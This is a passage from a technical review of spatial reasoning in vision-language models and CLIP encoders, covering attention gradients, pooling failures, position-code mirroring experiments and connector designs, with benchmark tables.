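The researchers found that adding object categories raised accuracy considerably, while adding arrangements per pair hardly changed it. This is plausibly because a model can memorise the ordered pairs of a few objects, but with many objects a rule that works for any object is easier to learn. The training setup also rewards learning direction far more often than web data does. With 15 categories in the training pairs, ten images per ordered pair and batches of 50, a two-object image shares its batch with an image of the same objects swapped about one time in five.

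To find the mechanism, Yamamoto and colleagues reduced each encoder to a single attention layer with four heads and no MLP. The image vector is then just what the class token collects from the cells. The state of cell j is the sum of a content vector e_j and a position vector p_j, and the same holds for the class token c. Leaving out bias terms and scaling, the class token's attention score for cell j is

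(e_c + p_c) · W(e_j + p_j) = e_c·We_j + e_c·Wp_j + p_c·We_j + p_c·Wp_j,

where W combines the query and key matrices. The terms with e_j depend on which object is in the cell, and the terms with p_j only on where the cell is. In the trained model, the content–position term e_c·Wp_j rises or falls steadily along the row. This is the horizontal attention gradient. In one head it rises to the right, so that the class token attends more to whichever object is on the right. The other three heads lean left.

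The gradient has to be steep enough that position affects a head's scores more than object identity does. Let T be the difference in scores due to the two objects' identities, and Π the difference due to their cells. With the cup on the left, the left-hand object's score exceeds the other's by Π + T, and after the objects are swapped, by Π − T. The same side scores higher both times only if |Π| > |T|. If Π is 1.0 and T is 0.4, the differences are 1.4 and 0.6, so the left-hand object scores higher both times. If Π is only 0.2, they are 0.6 and −0.2, so the cup scores higher both times. For a pair of objects that the model never saw together, T could be anything, so Π has to be large.

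Heads that lean in opposite directions give the class token different mixtures for the two arrangements. Models with a single head never clearly exceeded 50%. When the researchers cut a trained model down to two heads and trained it further, each pair that worked had one head leaning left and one leaning right.

Removing the gradient at test time shows that the model depends on it. The last column below also removes two smaller position terms, p_c·Wp_j and one from the query bias.

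| Setting | Full model (%) | Content–position term removed (%) | All three position terms removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 categories, "left" captions only | 82 | 55 | 50 |
| 25 categories, "left" captions only | 89 | 61 | 50 |
| 20 categories, "left" and "right" captions | 92 | 64 | 44 |
| Three objects, all three relations correct | 82 | 28 | 17 |

Removing p_c·Wp_j alone lowered the score by at most one point. In the two-object tests, the damaged model still recognised which objects were present, so it had mainly lost their order. The third row required a text encoder with two layers, and the fourth required two layers in both encoders.

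The gradient also appeared in images of 4 by 4 cells, where accuracy on new pairs reached 98%. A model with rotary position encoding and no position vectors learned the task too. Its tendency to favor left or right seems to arise both because the rotation acts on a constant bias in the keys and because the keys of all objects point in nearly the same direction, so rotating them according to position changes every object's score in a similar way.

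This shows that contrastive training can produce a left–right mechanism, but not that CLIP has one. Attempts to teach direction to larger models have had mixed results. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on about 374,000 annotated photographs, with up to 100% of the captions stating a true spatial relation. Left–right accuracy on What'sUp averaged 50.0%, and more relational captions didn't raise it. When they put the swapped counterpart of every example in the same batch, accuracy was 47% to 53%. Each model saw only 29 million samples, which is few for a CLIP model, so longer training might still work, but a lack of spatial captions can't be the whole problem.

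### Lost in pooling, or out of the score's reach

A score at chance can have either of two causes. The pooled vector may still contain the relation, but in a direction that no caption's vector aligns with, which Mostajabdaveh and Zhou call an access failure. Alternatively, the relation may be present in the patch vectors but missing from the pooled vector, which they call a pooling failure. They found both in ten encoders that include versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2.

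On the 206 left–right photographs from What'sUp, a linear probe on the pooled vector was right 65% to 94% of the time for object pairs it hadn't trained on. Accuracy rose to between 77% and 99% when the probe used

z⁻ = ½ (z(I) − z(FI)),

where z(I) is the pooled vector of the photograph and z(FI) that of its mirror image. The subtraction removes whatever mirroring leaves unchanged. It needs a second encoding of the mirrored photograph, however, so the lower range is the fairer measure of what one pooled vector holds. The encoders' own scores failed on the same photographs. Given a caption and the two photographs of one object pair, they ranked the matching photograph first 50.2% of the time on average.

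The direction that separates "left" captions from "right" captions was almost perpendicular to the direction that separates left from right among the image vectors (the cosine never exceeded 0.08). The researchers searched a million captions per encoder for better wording, but nine of the ten encoders stayed near chance on held-out photographs. The exception was ConvNeXt-CLIP, which reached a median of 68% with a garbled pair of captions about a blanket and a chair.

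To study the pooling failure, the researchers pasted two cut-out objects on a plain background and rotated the arrangement in steps of 90°, keeping the objects upright. The two horizontal images in each set differ only in which object is on the left. Linear probes on the pooled vector could tell almost perfectly whether the pair was arranged horizontally or vertically, but they identified the object on the left with only 46% to 59% accuracy. Nonlinear probes reached at most 61%, although they easily recovered an artificial signal of the same strength that the researchers had added to the vectors. A fixed formula applied to the patch vectors identified which of the four arrangements was shown 81% to 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

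In the What'sUp photographs, the mug moves but the table doesn't, so a probe can pass the test if the pooled vector encodes which side of the frame the mug is on, even if it doesn't encode each object's position. This makes the What'sUp result look less impressive. On the cluttered photographs of VSR, the score of the probe on the pooled vector fell to 48–53%.

### The spatial moment

The formula multiplies each patch vector p_j by the patch's horizontal coordinate x_j, which runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and averages the results:

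X = (1/N) Σ_j x_j p_j.

The score for "A left of B" is X · (t_B − t_A), where X is rescaled to length one and t_A and t_B are the text vectors for the two object names. A small example has five patches in a row, at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The cup's patch has a similarity of 0.9 with the word "cup", the plate's patch has a similarity of 0.9 with "plate", and all other similarities are 0.1. The results below leave out the rescaling, which doesn't affect the sign.

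| Arrangement | Average similarity to "cup" | Average similarity to "plate" | Moment for "cup" | Moment for "plate" | Score for "cup left of plate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup at −0.5, plate at 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Cup at 0.5, plate at −0.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.16 |

The plain averages are the same for both rows, but the moments have opposite signs. In a real encoder, the patch vectors must first be made comparable with text vectors, and applying the encoder's last projection to each one doesn't achieve this. With CLIP ViT-B/16, this method scored 13% on What'sUp, far worse than guessing, which is consistent with earlier findings that the last attention block mixes information between patches. Splitting the pooled vector into each patch's contribution instead raised the score to 77%.

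Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also tested the moment for image search on 118,287 COCO photographs. Every wrong candidate contained the same two kinds of object in the reverse arrangement. The ordinary score ranked the right photograph above a wrong one in 51% to 53% of comparisons, and adding the moment raised this to between 81% and 96%. With 21 candidates, adding the moment raised how often the right photograph ranked first from about 5% to between 37% and 75%.

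These figures are for queries already split into two objects and a relation. When an automatic parser split free text instead, average accuracy in the comparisons fell from 87% to 63%. Using the moment made ordinary caption search worse. For captions in which the parser found a relation, the share of correct first results fell from 29–53% to 19–30%. The method also assumes that each object appears only once, because it would give three cups a single average location.

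### Why a symmetric score cancels direction

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, prove that some ways of scoring can't register direction however good the encoder is. The simplest case is a score that treats the caption as a bag of words, since "cup left of plate" and "plate left of cup" contain the same words. The other case is a score that compares relations between patches with relations between words. Let π_i,cup be the weight with which patch i matches the word "cup", and A_ij some relation between patches i and j. The score then contains the sum

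Σ_ij π_i,cup A_ij π_j,plate.

If A_ij is a distance or a similarity, it equals A_ji, so swapping the two nouns leaves the sum unchanged. With a signed relation such as A_ij = x_i − x_j, swapping them changes the sum's sign. The sum is then a positive factor times c_cup − c_plate, where each c is the average position of the patches, weighted by how well they match that noun. In the example above, if only the objects' own patches have weight, this difference is −1 when the cup is on the left, and swapping the nouns makes it +1.

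The proof doesn't apply to CLIP's ordinary score, because CLIP's text encoder processes the whole sentence and gives the two captions different vectors. Li and colleagues found no exact ties. The nearly perpendicular directions that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou measured are a better explanation there.

Li and colleagues used the signed difference as a readout, without any training, and compared its accuracy (in per cent) with that of the ordinary scores and two full vision-language models on the same questions. Questions in What'sUp-A, the table-and-chair half of What'sUp, have four possible answers, and those in the other sets have two.

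| Method | Visual Genome, left–right | COCO-spatial | VSR, horizontal | What'sUp-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary score | 49.6 | 45.3 | 53.9 | 27.0 |
| SigLIP 2, ordinary score | 50.0 | 49.0 | 54.7 | 29.2 |
| CLIP, signed difference | 90.5 | 92.3 | 73.9 | 31.6 |
| SigLIP 2, signed difference | 92.1 | 96.5 | 76.1 | 74.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, written answer | 65.7 | 65.6 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, written answer | 89.7 | 96.2 | 88.0 | 99.4 |

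When an unrelated photograph replaced the correct one, all six methods scored between 48% and 51% on the Visual Genome questions, so the high scores there depend on the picture. Hoehing and colleagues, who reported scores of 56–57%, warned that many Visual Genome captions are ambiguous, but ambiguity can't explain much of the shortfall if CLIP's unmodified patch vectors are enough to score 90%. On What'sUp-A, the method mostly fails with CLIP, and the error analysis points to trouble locating the objects.

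### What carries over to models that use patch vectors

The connectors of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL receive patch vectors, so the loss in pooling and the mismatch with caption vectors don't affect these models. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP model as its encoder, but CLIP's chance-level scores are therefore no evidence that LLaVA-1.5 lacks the information to work out where the cup is. LLaVA-1.5 scores 66% on the Visual Genome questions, while simple arithmetic on CLIP's patch vectors scores 90%, which suggests that many of LLaVA-1.5's errors arise after the encoder. The comparison is loose because the two results may come from different CLIP models or layers.

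The patch results show that a patch vector identifies the object in its patch, but not that it encodes the patch's position. Both the spatial moment and the signed difference take each patch's coordinate from the known grid, so they would work even if the vectors held no information about location. A language model is not given these coordinates and depends on position information inside the vectors or on the order and numbering of its image tokens.

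The order and numbering of image tokens can be enough to tell where objects are, at least in a toy model. Yamamoto and colleagues fed a small language model image tokens that contained only object identity, in spatial order. The language model's own position embeddings were its only source of information about location, and it described 94% of new object pairs correctly. Its first layer showed the same kind of attention gradient across the image tokens.

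## What happens when only the encoder's position code is changed

Unlike Yamamoto and colleagues' toy language model, a pretrained vision-language model also receives whatever position information its image encoder has put into the patch vectors. Researchers can test how much the model's answers depend on this information by editing the encoder's position code without changing the picture.

### Removing or scrambling the code

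Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, changed the position code in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder in two ways. Masking sets every patch's column number to zero, so the rotary code places all patches in the same column. Shuffling randomly reassigns the existing column numbers among the patches. They also masked and shuffled the row numbers, and they shuffled the learned position vectors of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, another open model. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the two halves of What'sUp, averaged over each pair of opposite relations (guessing gives 25%).

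| Model and edit | Left–right, table and chair | On–under, table and chair | Left–right, tabletop | Front–behind, tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unedited | 67 | 92 | 99 | 89 |
| Columns masked | 1 | 45 | 5 | 33 |
| Rows masked | 63 | 31 | 58 | 46 |
| Columns shuffled | 0 | 26 | 2 | 33 |
| Rows shuffled | 33 | 20 | 12 | 39 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, columns shuffled | 48 | 88 | 55 | 74 |
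| Rows shuffled | 85 | 73 | 95 | 42 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B needs the column code to tell left from right. Its results only partly support Zhang and colleagues' broader conclusion that the column code serves horizontal relations and the row code serves vertical and depth relations, with little overlap. Masking the columns also cut the model's accuracy on "on" from 100% to 36%, and shuffling the rows nearly destroyed its left–right accuracy on the tabletop. The results for LLaVA-OneVision, which scored about 99% on both halves before the edits, fit the conclusion much better. *Where Vision Controls the Answer* (Liu and Chen, 2026) also reports a separation, on computer-generated scenes. According to Cui, Yang and colleagues' summary, removing the column channel impaired a different axis from removing the row channel.

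The edits harmed the models' spatial judgments much more than their ability to recognize the attributes of objects. When both rows and columns were masked, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 11% on one half of What'sUp and from 94% to 7% on the other, but only from 91% to 86% on questions about attributes.

The left–right scores are oddly far below the 25% or so that a model should get if it had only lost track of direction. Cui, Yang and colleagues found a likely reason when they shuffled the columns. Most of the left–right answers that changed in the Qwen models became "on" or "under", so the models seem to stop treating the arrangement as horizontal when the columns are scrambled. These ablations show that the code is necessary, but not that it determines which side the model names. Showing that would take an edit whose effect on the answer can be predicted in advance.

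### Mirroring the columns

The edit that Cui, Yang and colleagues chose is a mirror. In a grid of W columns, the column number w becomes

w′ = W − 1 − w.

The edit mirrors the patches' position codes from left to right without moving any pixels. In a photograph 32 patches wide, with the cup in column 7 and the plate in column 24, the cup's patches get the number 24 and the plate's patches get the number 7. In InternVL3, which has a learned embedding, each patch receives the position vector of the mirrored slot. In Qwen3-VL, the edit applies to both position codes. For every question, the researchers compared the model's answer after the edit with its answer when the photograph itself is flipped.

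Renumbering the patches should have some effect, since it is close to moving them. It is like cutting the photograph into small squares and laying them out in mirrored order without mirroring the picture inside each square. But a real flip also changes the content of the patches (such as which way a cup's handle points) and the order of the image tokens, which are the other two possible sources of information about direction.

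The table shows results, in per cent, for the 383 left–right questions in CV-Bench. The last two columns cover only the questions the model answers correctly on both the original and the flipped photograph.

| Model | Accuracy | Unedited answer equals flipped-photo answer | Mirrored-code answer equals flipped-photo answer | Answers changed by mirroring encoder columns | Answers changed by mirroring language-model width ids |
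|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.1 | 46.0 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.1 | 8.6 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 0.3 |
| InternVL3-2B | 72.1 | 19.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.2 | 6.3 | 89.6 | 93.9 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.2 | 8.6 | 93.2 | 95.5 | 1.2 |

Mirroring the columns in the encoder's position code gave the same answer as flipping the image itself on 84% to 93% of the questions. It changed only 3% to 8% of the models' correct above–below answers.

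The opposite experiment flips the pixels and then mirrors the column numbers back. This moved the answer away from the one given for the flipped photograph on 84% of the questions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 76% in InternVL3-2B and 91% in Qwen3-VL-4B. The answer should have stayed the same if it followed the direction of the cup's handle. The figure for Qwen2.5-VL-3B is only 43%, but that model often gives the same answer to a photograph and its mirror image, which leaves less room for a change.

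### How much of the effect is direction

Some of these changes may be due only to disruption, since the CV-Bench questions have just two options. Cui, Yang and colleagues' controls, which rearrange the columns without mirroring them, considerably weaken the simple reading.

A half-grid shift adds half the grid's width to every column number and wraps around at the edge. It changed 78% to 84% of the left–right answers in four models, while the mirror changed 83% to 95%. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, the mirror's higher rate could be due to chance.

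However, the shift can itself reverse the left-right order of two objects. With 32 columns, it moves a cup from column 7 to 23 and a plate from column 24 to 8, which reverses their order. Two objects in columns 3 and 12 move to 19 and 28 and keep their order. Random shuffles also reverse the order of two objects about half the time. In an analysis added after seeing the main results, the researchers located both objects in 57% to 63% of the questions and sorted the random shuffles by their effect on the objects' order. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

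| Edit to the encoder's columns | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle, order kept | 42 | 31 | 44 | 17 |
| Random shuffle, order reversed | 61 | 62 | 70 | 45 |
| Mirror | 84 | 96 | 87 | 94 |

Reversing the objects' order makes a difference of 19 to 31 points in all four models. But shuffles that keep the order still change many answers, so much of a random edit's effect is general disruption.

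It is also unclear whether the models use the order of the two objects or only the half of the picture that the subject is in. A cup in the left half is usually to the left of the plate, so a model could score well with either rule. The half-grid shift always moves the subject into the other half. In InternVL3-2B, it changed 97% of the answers when the order stayed the same and 83% when the order reversed, which suggests that this model uses the half rather than the order. In the three Qwen models, the share of changed answers was 27 to 50 percentage points higher when the shift reversed the order, which suggests that order matters. Cui, Yang and colleagues did not separate the two possibilities.

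What'sUp is a stricter test because it has four options. Mirroring the columns changed at least 99% of the left–right answers that the models had right in both orientations. The share that went to the opposite side was 72% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 82% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 91% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 95% in InternVL3-2B. The half-grid shift had a similar effect, with 67% to 97% of the answers it changed going to the opposite side. In the Qwen models, random shuffles sent only 3% to 39% of the answers they changed to the opposite side, and random choice among the three other options would give 33%.

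The mirror and the shift both keep most neighbouring columns together, whereas a random shuffle scatters a cup's patches across the picture. A plausible explanation is that the model can still find a cup in a new place only if the cup stays in one piece. The four-option results are therefore good evidence that a coherent change of the code moves an object to the other side, but they don't show that this effect is specific to the mirror.

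In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, part of the mirror's effect is a shift toward "left", which the model already answers too often. It answers "left" to 71% of the CV-Bench questions, though "left" is correct for only 48%. In the second-to-last column of the first CV-Bench table, the mirror changed all of the model's "right" answers but only 62% of its "left" answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it changed 98% of the "right" answers and 93% of the "left" answers.

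### The language model's numbering and order

The language model could still get information about direction from its own position ids or from the order of the image tokens. Mirroring the ids changed at most 2.5% of the answers in the CV-Bench table. For Qwen2.5-VL, this is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the ids, because its width ids barely rotate the language model's queries and keys. InternVL3-2B is a much better test because the same edit changes its rotation angles by 0.32 radians on average, compared with at most 0.006 in Qwen2.5-VL. Its answers still hardly changed.

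To test the effect of token order, the researchers moved each image token to the mirrored place in its row but kept its id unchanged. This changed 2% to 3% of the left–right answers in the two Qwen2.5-VL models, slightly fewer than reversing the order of the rows, which should not affect left and right. It changed 2.0% of the answers in InternVL3-2B and 0.3% in Qwen3-VL-4B.

When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the language model's width ids in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on the tabletop half of What'sUp did fall, from 94% to 81%. Their edit also scrambled the ids of the text tokens, which Cui, Yang and colleagues left unchanged, and that may explain why the results differ.

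These null results hold when the encoder's code is intact. When Cui, Yang and colleagues removed the column code, left–right accuracy fell to between 48% and 50% in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3-2B (the 3B Qwen model answered "left" 99% of the time). Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B each still answered fewer than 50 questions correctly in both orientations. Mirroring the language model's ids and token order together changed about 30% of those answers. Some of the correct answers must be due to luck, so the evidence is limited, but the language model could contain a weak backup. Cui, Prakash and colleagues likewise describe ordering information in the image tokens as a secondary mechanism.

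Order may matter more when the encoder never processes the whole picture at once. When InternVL3-2B receives a photograph as two separately encoded halves, its left–right accuracy is 67%, and swapping the halves lowers it to 63%. By default, however, the model also receives a thumbnail of the full picture. With the thumbnail included, mirroring the ids and the order of the tiles changed only 2.8% of the answers.

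### Which encoder layers matter

Qwen2.5-VL's encoder applies its rotary position code again in every layer, so the researchers could mirror the columns in some layers and leave the others unedited.

| Layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder with mirrored columns | Left–right answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| All 32 | 95.4 |
| The four full-attention layers (8th, 16th, 24th, 32nd) | 95.4 |
| The 32nd alone | 72.5 |
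| The 8th, 16th and 24th | 18.7 |
| The 28 windowed layers | 6.7 |

It makes sense that the windowed layers contribute little, since a cup and a plate in different windows can't exchange information there. But the architecture gave no reason to expect the last layer to dominate. It dominates even more in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where mirroring it alone changed as many answers as mirroring all 32 layers. When the researchers mirrored every layer except the last in that model, 69 answers changed from "right" to "left" and only one changed the other way, so mirroring the earlier layers seems mainly to make the model fall back on its default answer, "left".

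The experiment shows which layers' rotations affect the answer, not where the encoder first represents the cup's position. The other models have different encoders, and the researchers didn't break down those models' results by layer.

### Mirroring the rows

Above–below answers depend less uniformly on the row code. Mirroring the rows changed 51% to 70% of the above–below answers on CV-Bench that Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3-2B got right in both orientations, but a model choosing at random between two options would also change about half. Comparing the mirror with other row rearrangements gives stronger evidence. It changed more answers than the most disruptive of them, by 20 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 27 in InternVL3-2B, though the 10-point difference in Qwen2.5-VL-3B could be chance. On What'sUp, the mirror changed about 80% of the on–under answers, 33 to 58 points more than the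 other rearrangements.

Models may answer on–under questions partly from the content of the patches. When a photograph of a mug on a table is flipped upside down, the mug appears below the tabletop but still touches the surface that held it up. The support is still visible in the objects themselves, so "on" may be a defensible answer. The models kept their original answer for 28% to 50% of photographs flipped this way, but kept at most 4% of their left–right answers after a horizontal flip.

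Cui, Yang and colleagues then flipped the pixels vertically and restored the original row numbers. If only the position code mattered, the answers should have returned to the original ones. Among questions answered correctly in both orientations, 61% to 71% of the on–under answers returned, compared with 66% to 91% of the left–right answers in the horizontal version. The difference is clear only in InternVL3-2B. It may also have more to do with one object resting on another than with the vertical axis, because What'sUp has no questions about one object being above another without touching it.

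The order of the image tokens affects above–below answers more than left–right answers. Reversing the order of the rows changed 17% to 19% of the above–below answers in the Qwen2.5-VL models. But arranging the tokens column by column, which favours neither direction, changed 8% to 15%, so the effect of reversing the rows may also be due to disruption.

Mirroring the row code tests whether the tendency to judge the higher object as farther away depends on that code. On 314 depth questions from CV-Bench, mirroring the rows changed 44% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, while mirroring the columns changed 20%. If the model uses height as a cue for depth, mirroring the rows should mainly change the answers that agreed with the cue, because the other answers already agree with the reversed cue.

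| Edit to the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Answers that agreed with the height cue, changed (%) | Answers that went against it, changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rows mirrored | 51.0 | 17.2 |
| Rows shifted or shuffled | 24.1 | 10.3 |
| Columns mirrored | 16.3 | 27.6 |

The pattern was as predicted, although only 29 answers went against the cue. Shifting or shuffling the rows produced the same pattern, but more weakly. About 95% of the answers changed by any of these row edits now named the higher object as the closer one. So the model needs an intact row code to use the cue, but these results don't show that mirroring the rows reverses the cue. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The split disappeared in EmbSpatial-Bench, where the row mirror changed 56% of the answers that agreed with the cue and 54% of the others.

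### What the mirror damages

Mirroring the encoder's position code lowers counting accuracy, although flipping the photograph does not. On the 788 counting questions in CV-Bench, mirroring the encoder's columns lowered accuracy by 15.6 points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 18.3 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Mirroring the rows lowered it by 22.8 and 25.9 points, respectively. Accuracy did not change when the photograph was flipped or when the language model's position ids were mirrored.

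This may be because mirroring the position codes did not mirror the image inside each patch. If a cup spans several patches, its left-hand pieces now carry positions to the right of its right-hand pieces, and the outlines no longer join up. The cup is then harder to recognise as one object, and perhaps easier to count twice or miss. An experiment with printed words fits this account. Mirroring the columns changed the order of the letters and also disrupted their shapes. The models read none of the 100 words correctly, but about a third of their attempts began with the word's last letters in reverse order.

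The edit's effect held up better in localisation. When asked to draw a box around, say, the person on the left when there were two people, both Qwen2.5-VL models gave the box they would give for the flipped photograph in 56% to 57% of cases, compared with 4% to 6% without the edit. This supports the left–right result, because a box can land in many places and a model that the edit had merely disrupted would rarely produce the flipped photograph's box by chance.

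### The errors that remain

The encoder's code has a lot of influence over left and right, yet the models still make mistakes on these questions. A test by Cui, Yang and colleagues partly explains why. When they swapped the subject and the reference object, a model that had the layout backwards should have changed its answer, but in 64% to 93% of the errors, depending on the model and the axis, the model gave the same relation again.

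Some of these are default answers. Of the errors, 64% matched the model's answer to a blank image. A match is evidence of a default only if matches are more common among errors than among correct answers, which was true only for left–right questions in the two Qwen2.5-VL models (93% of errors against 63% of correct answers in the 3B model, and 66% against 50% in the 7B model). The rest may come from failing to find an object or to attach the relation to the right object. But a model that ignores the reference object would also repeat its answer whenever both objects are in the same half of the picture.

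Fine-tuning results also suggest that changing the language model can improve answers. SpatialLadder is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained further on spatial tasks. Cui, Yang and colleagues built hybrids of the two models, taking the encoder and connector from one and the language model from the other. The third column below gives accuracy on CV-Bench's left–right and above–below questions, and the last gives accuracy on 64 depth questions for which the height cue is wrong.

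| Encoder and connector | Language model | Relations (%) | Misleading depth questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 76.1 | 54.7 |
| SpatialLadder | SpatialLadder | 84.1 | 45.3 |
| Original | SpatialLadder | 85.3 | 39.1 |
| SpatialLadder | Original | 72.0 | 56.2 |

The fine-tuned language model achieves the whole gain with the original encoder, so the original encoder's output already contained the information that the better answers required. The drop in the last row is harder to interpret, because the fine-tuned encoder may not work well with a language model it wasn't trained with. The fine-tuned language model also does worse on the misleading depth questions, but there are only 64 of them. Mirroring the encoder's columns still had its usual effect in SpatialLadder and in three other spatially fine-tuned versions of the same model, but the researchers swapped components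 only in SpatialLadder.

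## What the connector passes to the language model

Cui, Yang and colleagues exchanged parts between Qwen2.5-VL-3B and SpatialLadder but kept each encoder with its own connector, so the experiment couldn't isolate the connector's effect on position information. That effect depends largely on whether each image token still represents one place in the picture, which varies between connector designs.

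### Three designs

The simplest connector converts each patch separately. In LLaVA, a two-layer network turns each patch vector into one image token, and the tokens keep the reading order of the grid. Each token has more dimensions than its patch vector, so the design doesn't force any loss of information, although training could still produce a network that ignores some of its input.

Qwen2.5-VL merges blocks of two by two patches. If p_(r,c) is the encoder's vector for row r and column c, counting from zero, the token for block (r, c) is

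t_(r,c) = MLP([p_(2r,2c); p_(2r,2c+1); p_(2r+1,2c); p_(2r+1,2c+1)]).

The square brackets mean that the four vectors are joined end to end in a fixed order, so the network can still tell whether a cup's handle is in the left or right half of the block. Averaging the vectors would have removed this information.

A resampler gives up the grid. It has a fixed number of learned query vectors u_k, and each of them collects information from all patches through attention:

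z_k = Σ_j softmax_j(u_k · W_K p_j / √d) W_V p_j.

Shuffling the patch vectors p_j doesn't change this sum. Unless the resampler adds a position code of its own, a cup's location can reach the language model only if the encoder has put it into the vectors and the resampler has learned to keep it. The order of the output tokens doesn't help the language model locate the cup either, because it doesn't correspond to positions in the image. Real resamplers stack several such steps. The Q-Former, the resampler in the BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP models, also lets the text influence its queries.

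*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes for one model of each type. The last column compares how many numbers represent the whole image after the connector with how many represent it before.

| Model | Connector | Patch vectors | Image tokens | Numbers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | One patch at a time | 576 of length 1,024 | 576 of length 4,096 | 400% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Two-by-two merging | 576 of length 1,280 | 144 of length 3,584 | 70% |
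| Idefics2-8B | Resampler | 576 of length 1,152 | 64 of length 4,096 | 40% |

### Resamplers and spatial tasks

*Honeybee* (2023) compared connectors on six spatial tests. With 256 image tokens each, a linear per-patch connector averaged 52.6 and a resampler 45.6. About 5.6 points of that 7-point gap come from one test, the position questions in the MME benchmark, and the resampler did better on one of the others. A third connector, which combines each patch's features with those of its neighbours, averaged 56.3, so mixing patches doesn't have to lower scores if the mixing stays local.

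*Spatial-Aware Efficient Projector for MLLMs via Multi-Layer Feature Aggregation* (2024) reports that the same local connector, a resampler and another token-reducing connector all did worse than a per-patch one. All three take features from a single level of the encoder. Two connectors that use several levels beat the per-patch one with a quarter of the tokens. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in LLaVA and InternVL3.5 the encoder's last layers hold less exact position information than its earlier ones, which may explain why using several levels helps.

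These comparisons score whole models, so a low score could also mean that the language model had trouble learning to use the tokens. *Lost in Space* (Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues, 2024) tests resamplers more directly. It trains linear probes on the output of two Q-Formers, first with the Q-Former frozen and then with it trained together with the probe. In one task, the probe predicts the box around the object that a phrase describes (RefCOCOg). In the others, it judges whether a caption is true, either about a spatial relation (VSR) or about which cell of a 3-by-3 grid an object is in. Guessing gives 50% on the caption tasks.

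| Task | BLIP-2, frozen | BLIP-2, trained | InstructBLIP, frozen | InstructBLIP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCOg boxes | 30.3 | 71.7 | 19.9 | 69.3 |
| VSR, all relations | 65.0 | 80.5 | 55.7 | 77.0 |
| VSR, projective relations (such as "left of") | 62.9 | 78.3 | 54.2 | 74.6 |
| Cell of a 3-by-3 grid | 69.5 | 81.4 | 63.1 | 80.9 |

The trained scores show that the encoder's output contained the locations and that a Q-Former can pass them on. Ordinary training hadn't taught these Q-Formers to do so in a form that a linear probe can read. More complex probes helped little, reaching at most 34.5 on the boxes. The frozen BLIP-2 version located large objects near the centre best, and Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that it summarises the most central things in a picture and neglects the rest. This is good evidence that the connector loses location information, but only for an older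 design that Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA don't use.

### Do the other connectors lose anything?

Li, Tang and colleagues looked for losses in all three designs. For each image they listed the k images with the most similar vectors, once before the connector and once after it, and computed

overlap = (number of images on both lists) / k.

Overlap is the share of neighbours that stay the same, so keeping two of three gives 67%. It never exceeded 62% in the three main datasets. It was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2, and only about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL.

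However, the overlap can be low even when no information is lost. Suppose an image has the vector (0, 0), image A has (2, 0) and image B has (0, 3), so A is the nearest neighbour. If the connector halves the second number, B moves to (0, 1.5) and becomes the nearest. Doubling that number would restore the original vectors. The neighbours can even improve, as they did in Qwen2.5-VL. In searches for photographs of the same bird species using these vectors, the share with a correct result among the first five rose from 11.7% to 26.4% after the connector. It fell from 21.8% to 17.2% in LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% in Idefics2.

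Li, Tang and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the original patch vectors, on a standardised scale, from the image tokens. On COCO photographs, the average error was 0.09 for LLaVA, 0.80 for Idefics2 and 1.07 for Qwen2.5-VL. If the error is an average over the numbers in a vector, as its size suggests, then predicting the mean vector every time would give about 1. That would mean the network for Qwen2.5-VL learned practically nothing, but it is hard to believe that the model's tokens contain so little, because it reads text and draws accurate boxes. The error also depends heavily on the type of network. For LLaVA, a transformer like those used for the other two models had an error of about 0.24, while a simple MLP had 0.05. They acknowledge that they can't separate the connector's losses from the limits of the reconstruction network.

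Comparisons within one model avoid some of this. LLaVA answered questions about photographs taken by blind people less accurately when the patches containing the answer were poorly reconstructed. Qwen2.5-VL showed no such relationship. None of these measurements is specifically about position.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, used synthetic pictures to probe for position and count before and after the connector. The probes classified relations as left, right, above or below, and counts from one to four. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the connector barely changed their accuracy, which went from 50.2% to 51.0% for relations and from 93.0% to 94.0% for counts.

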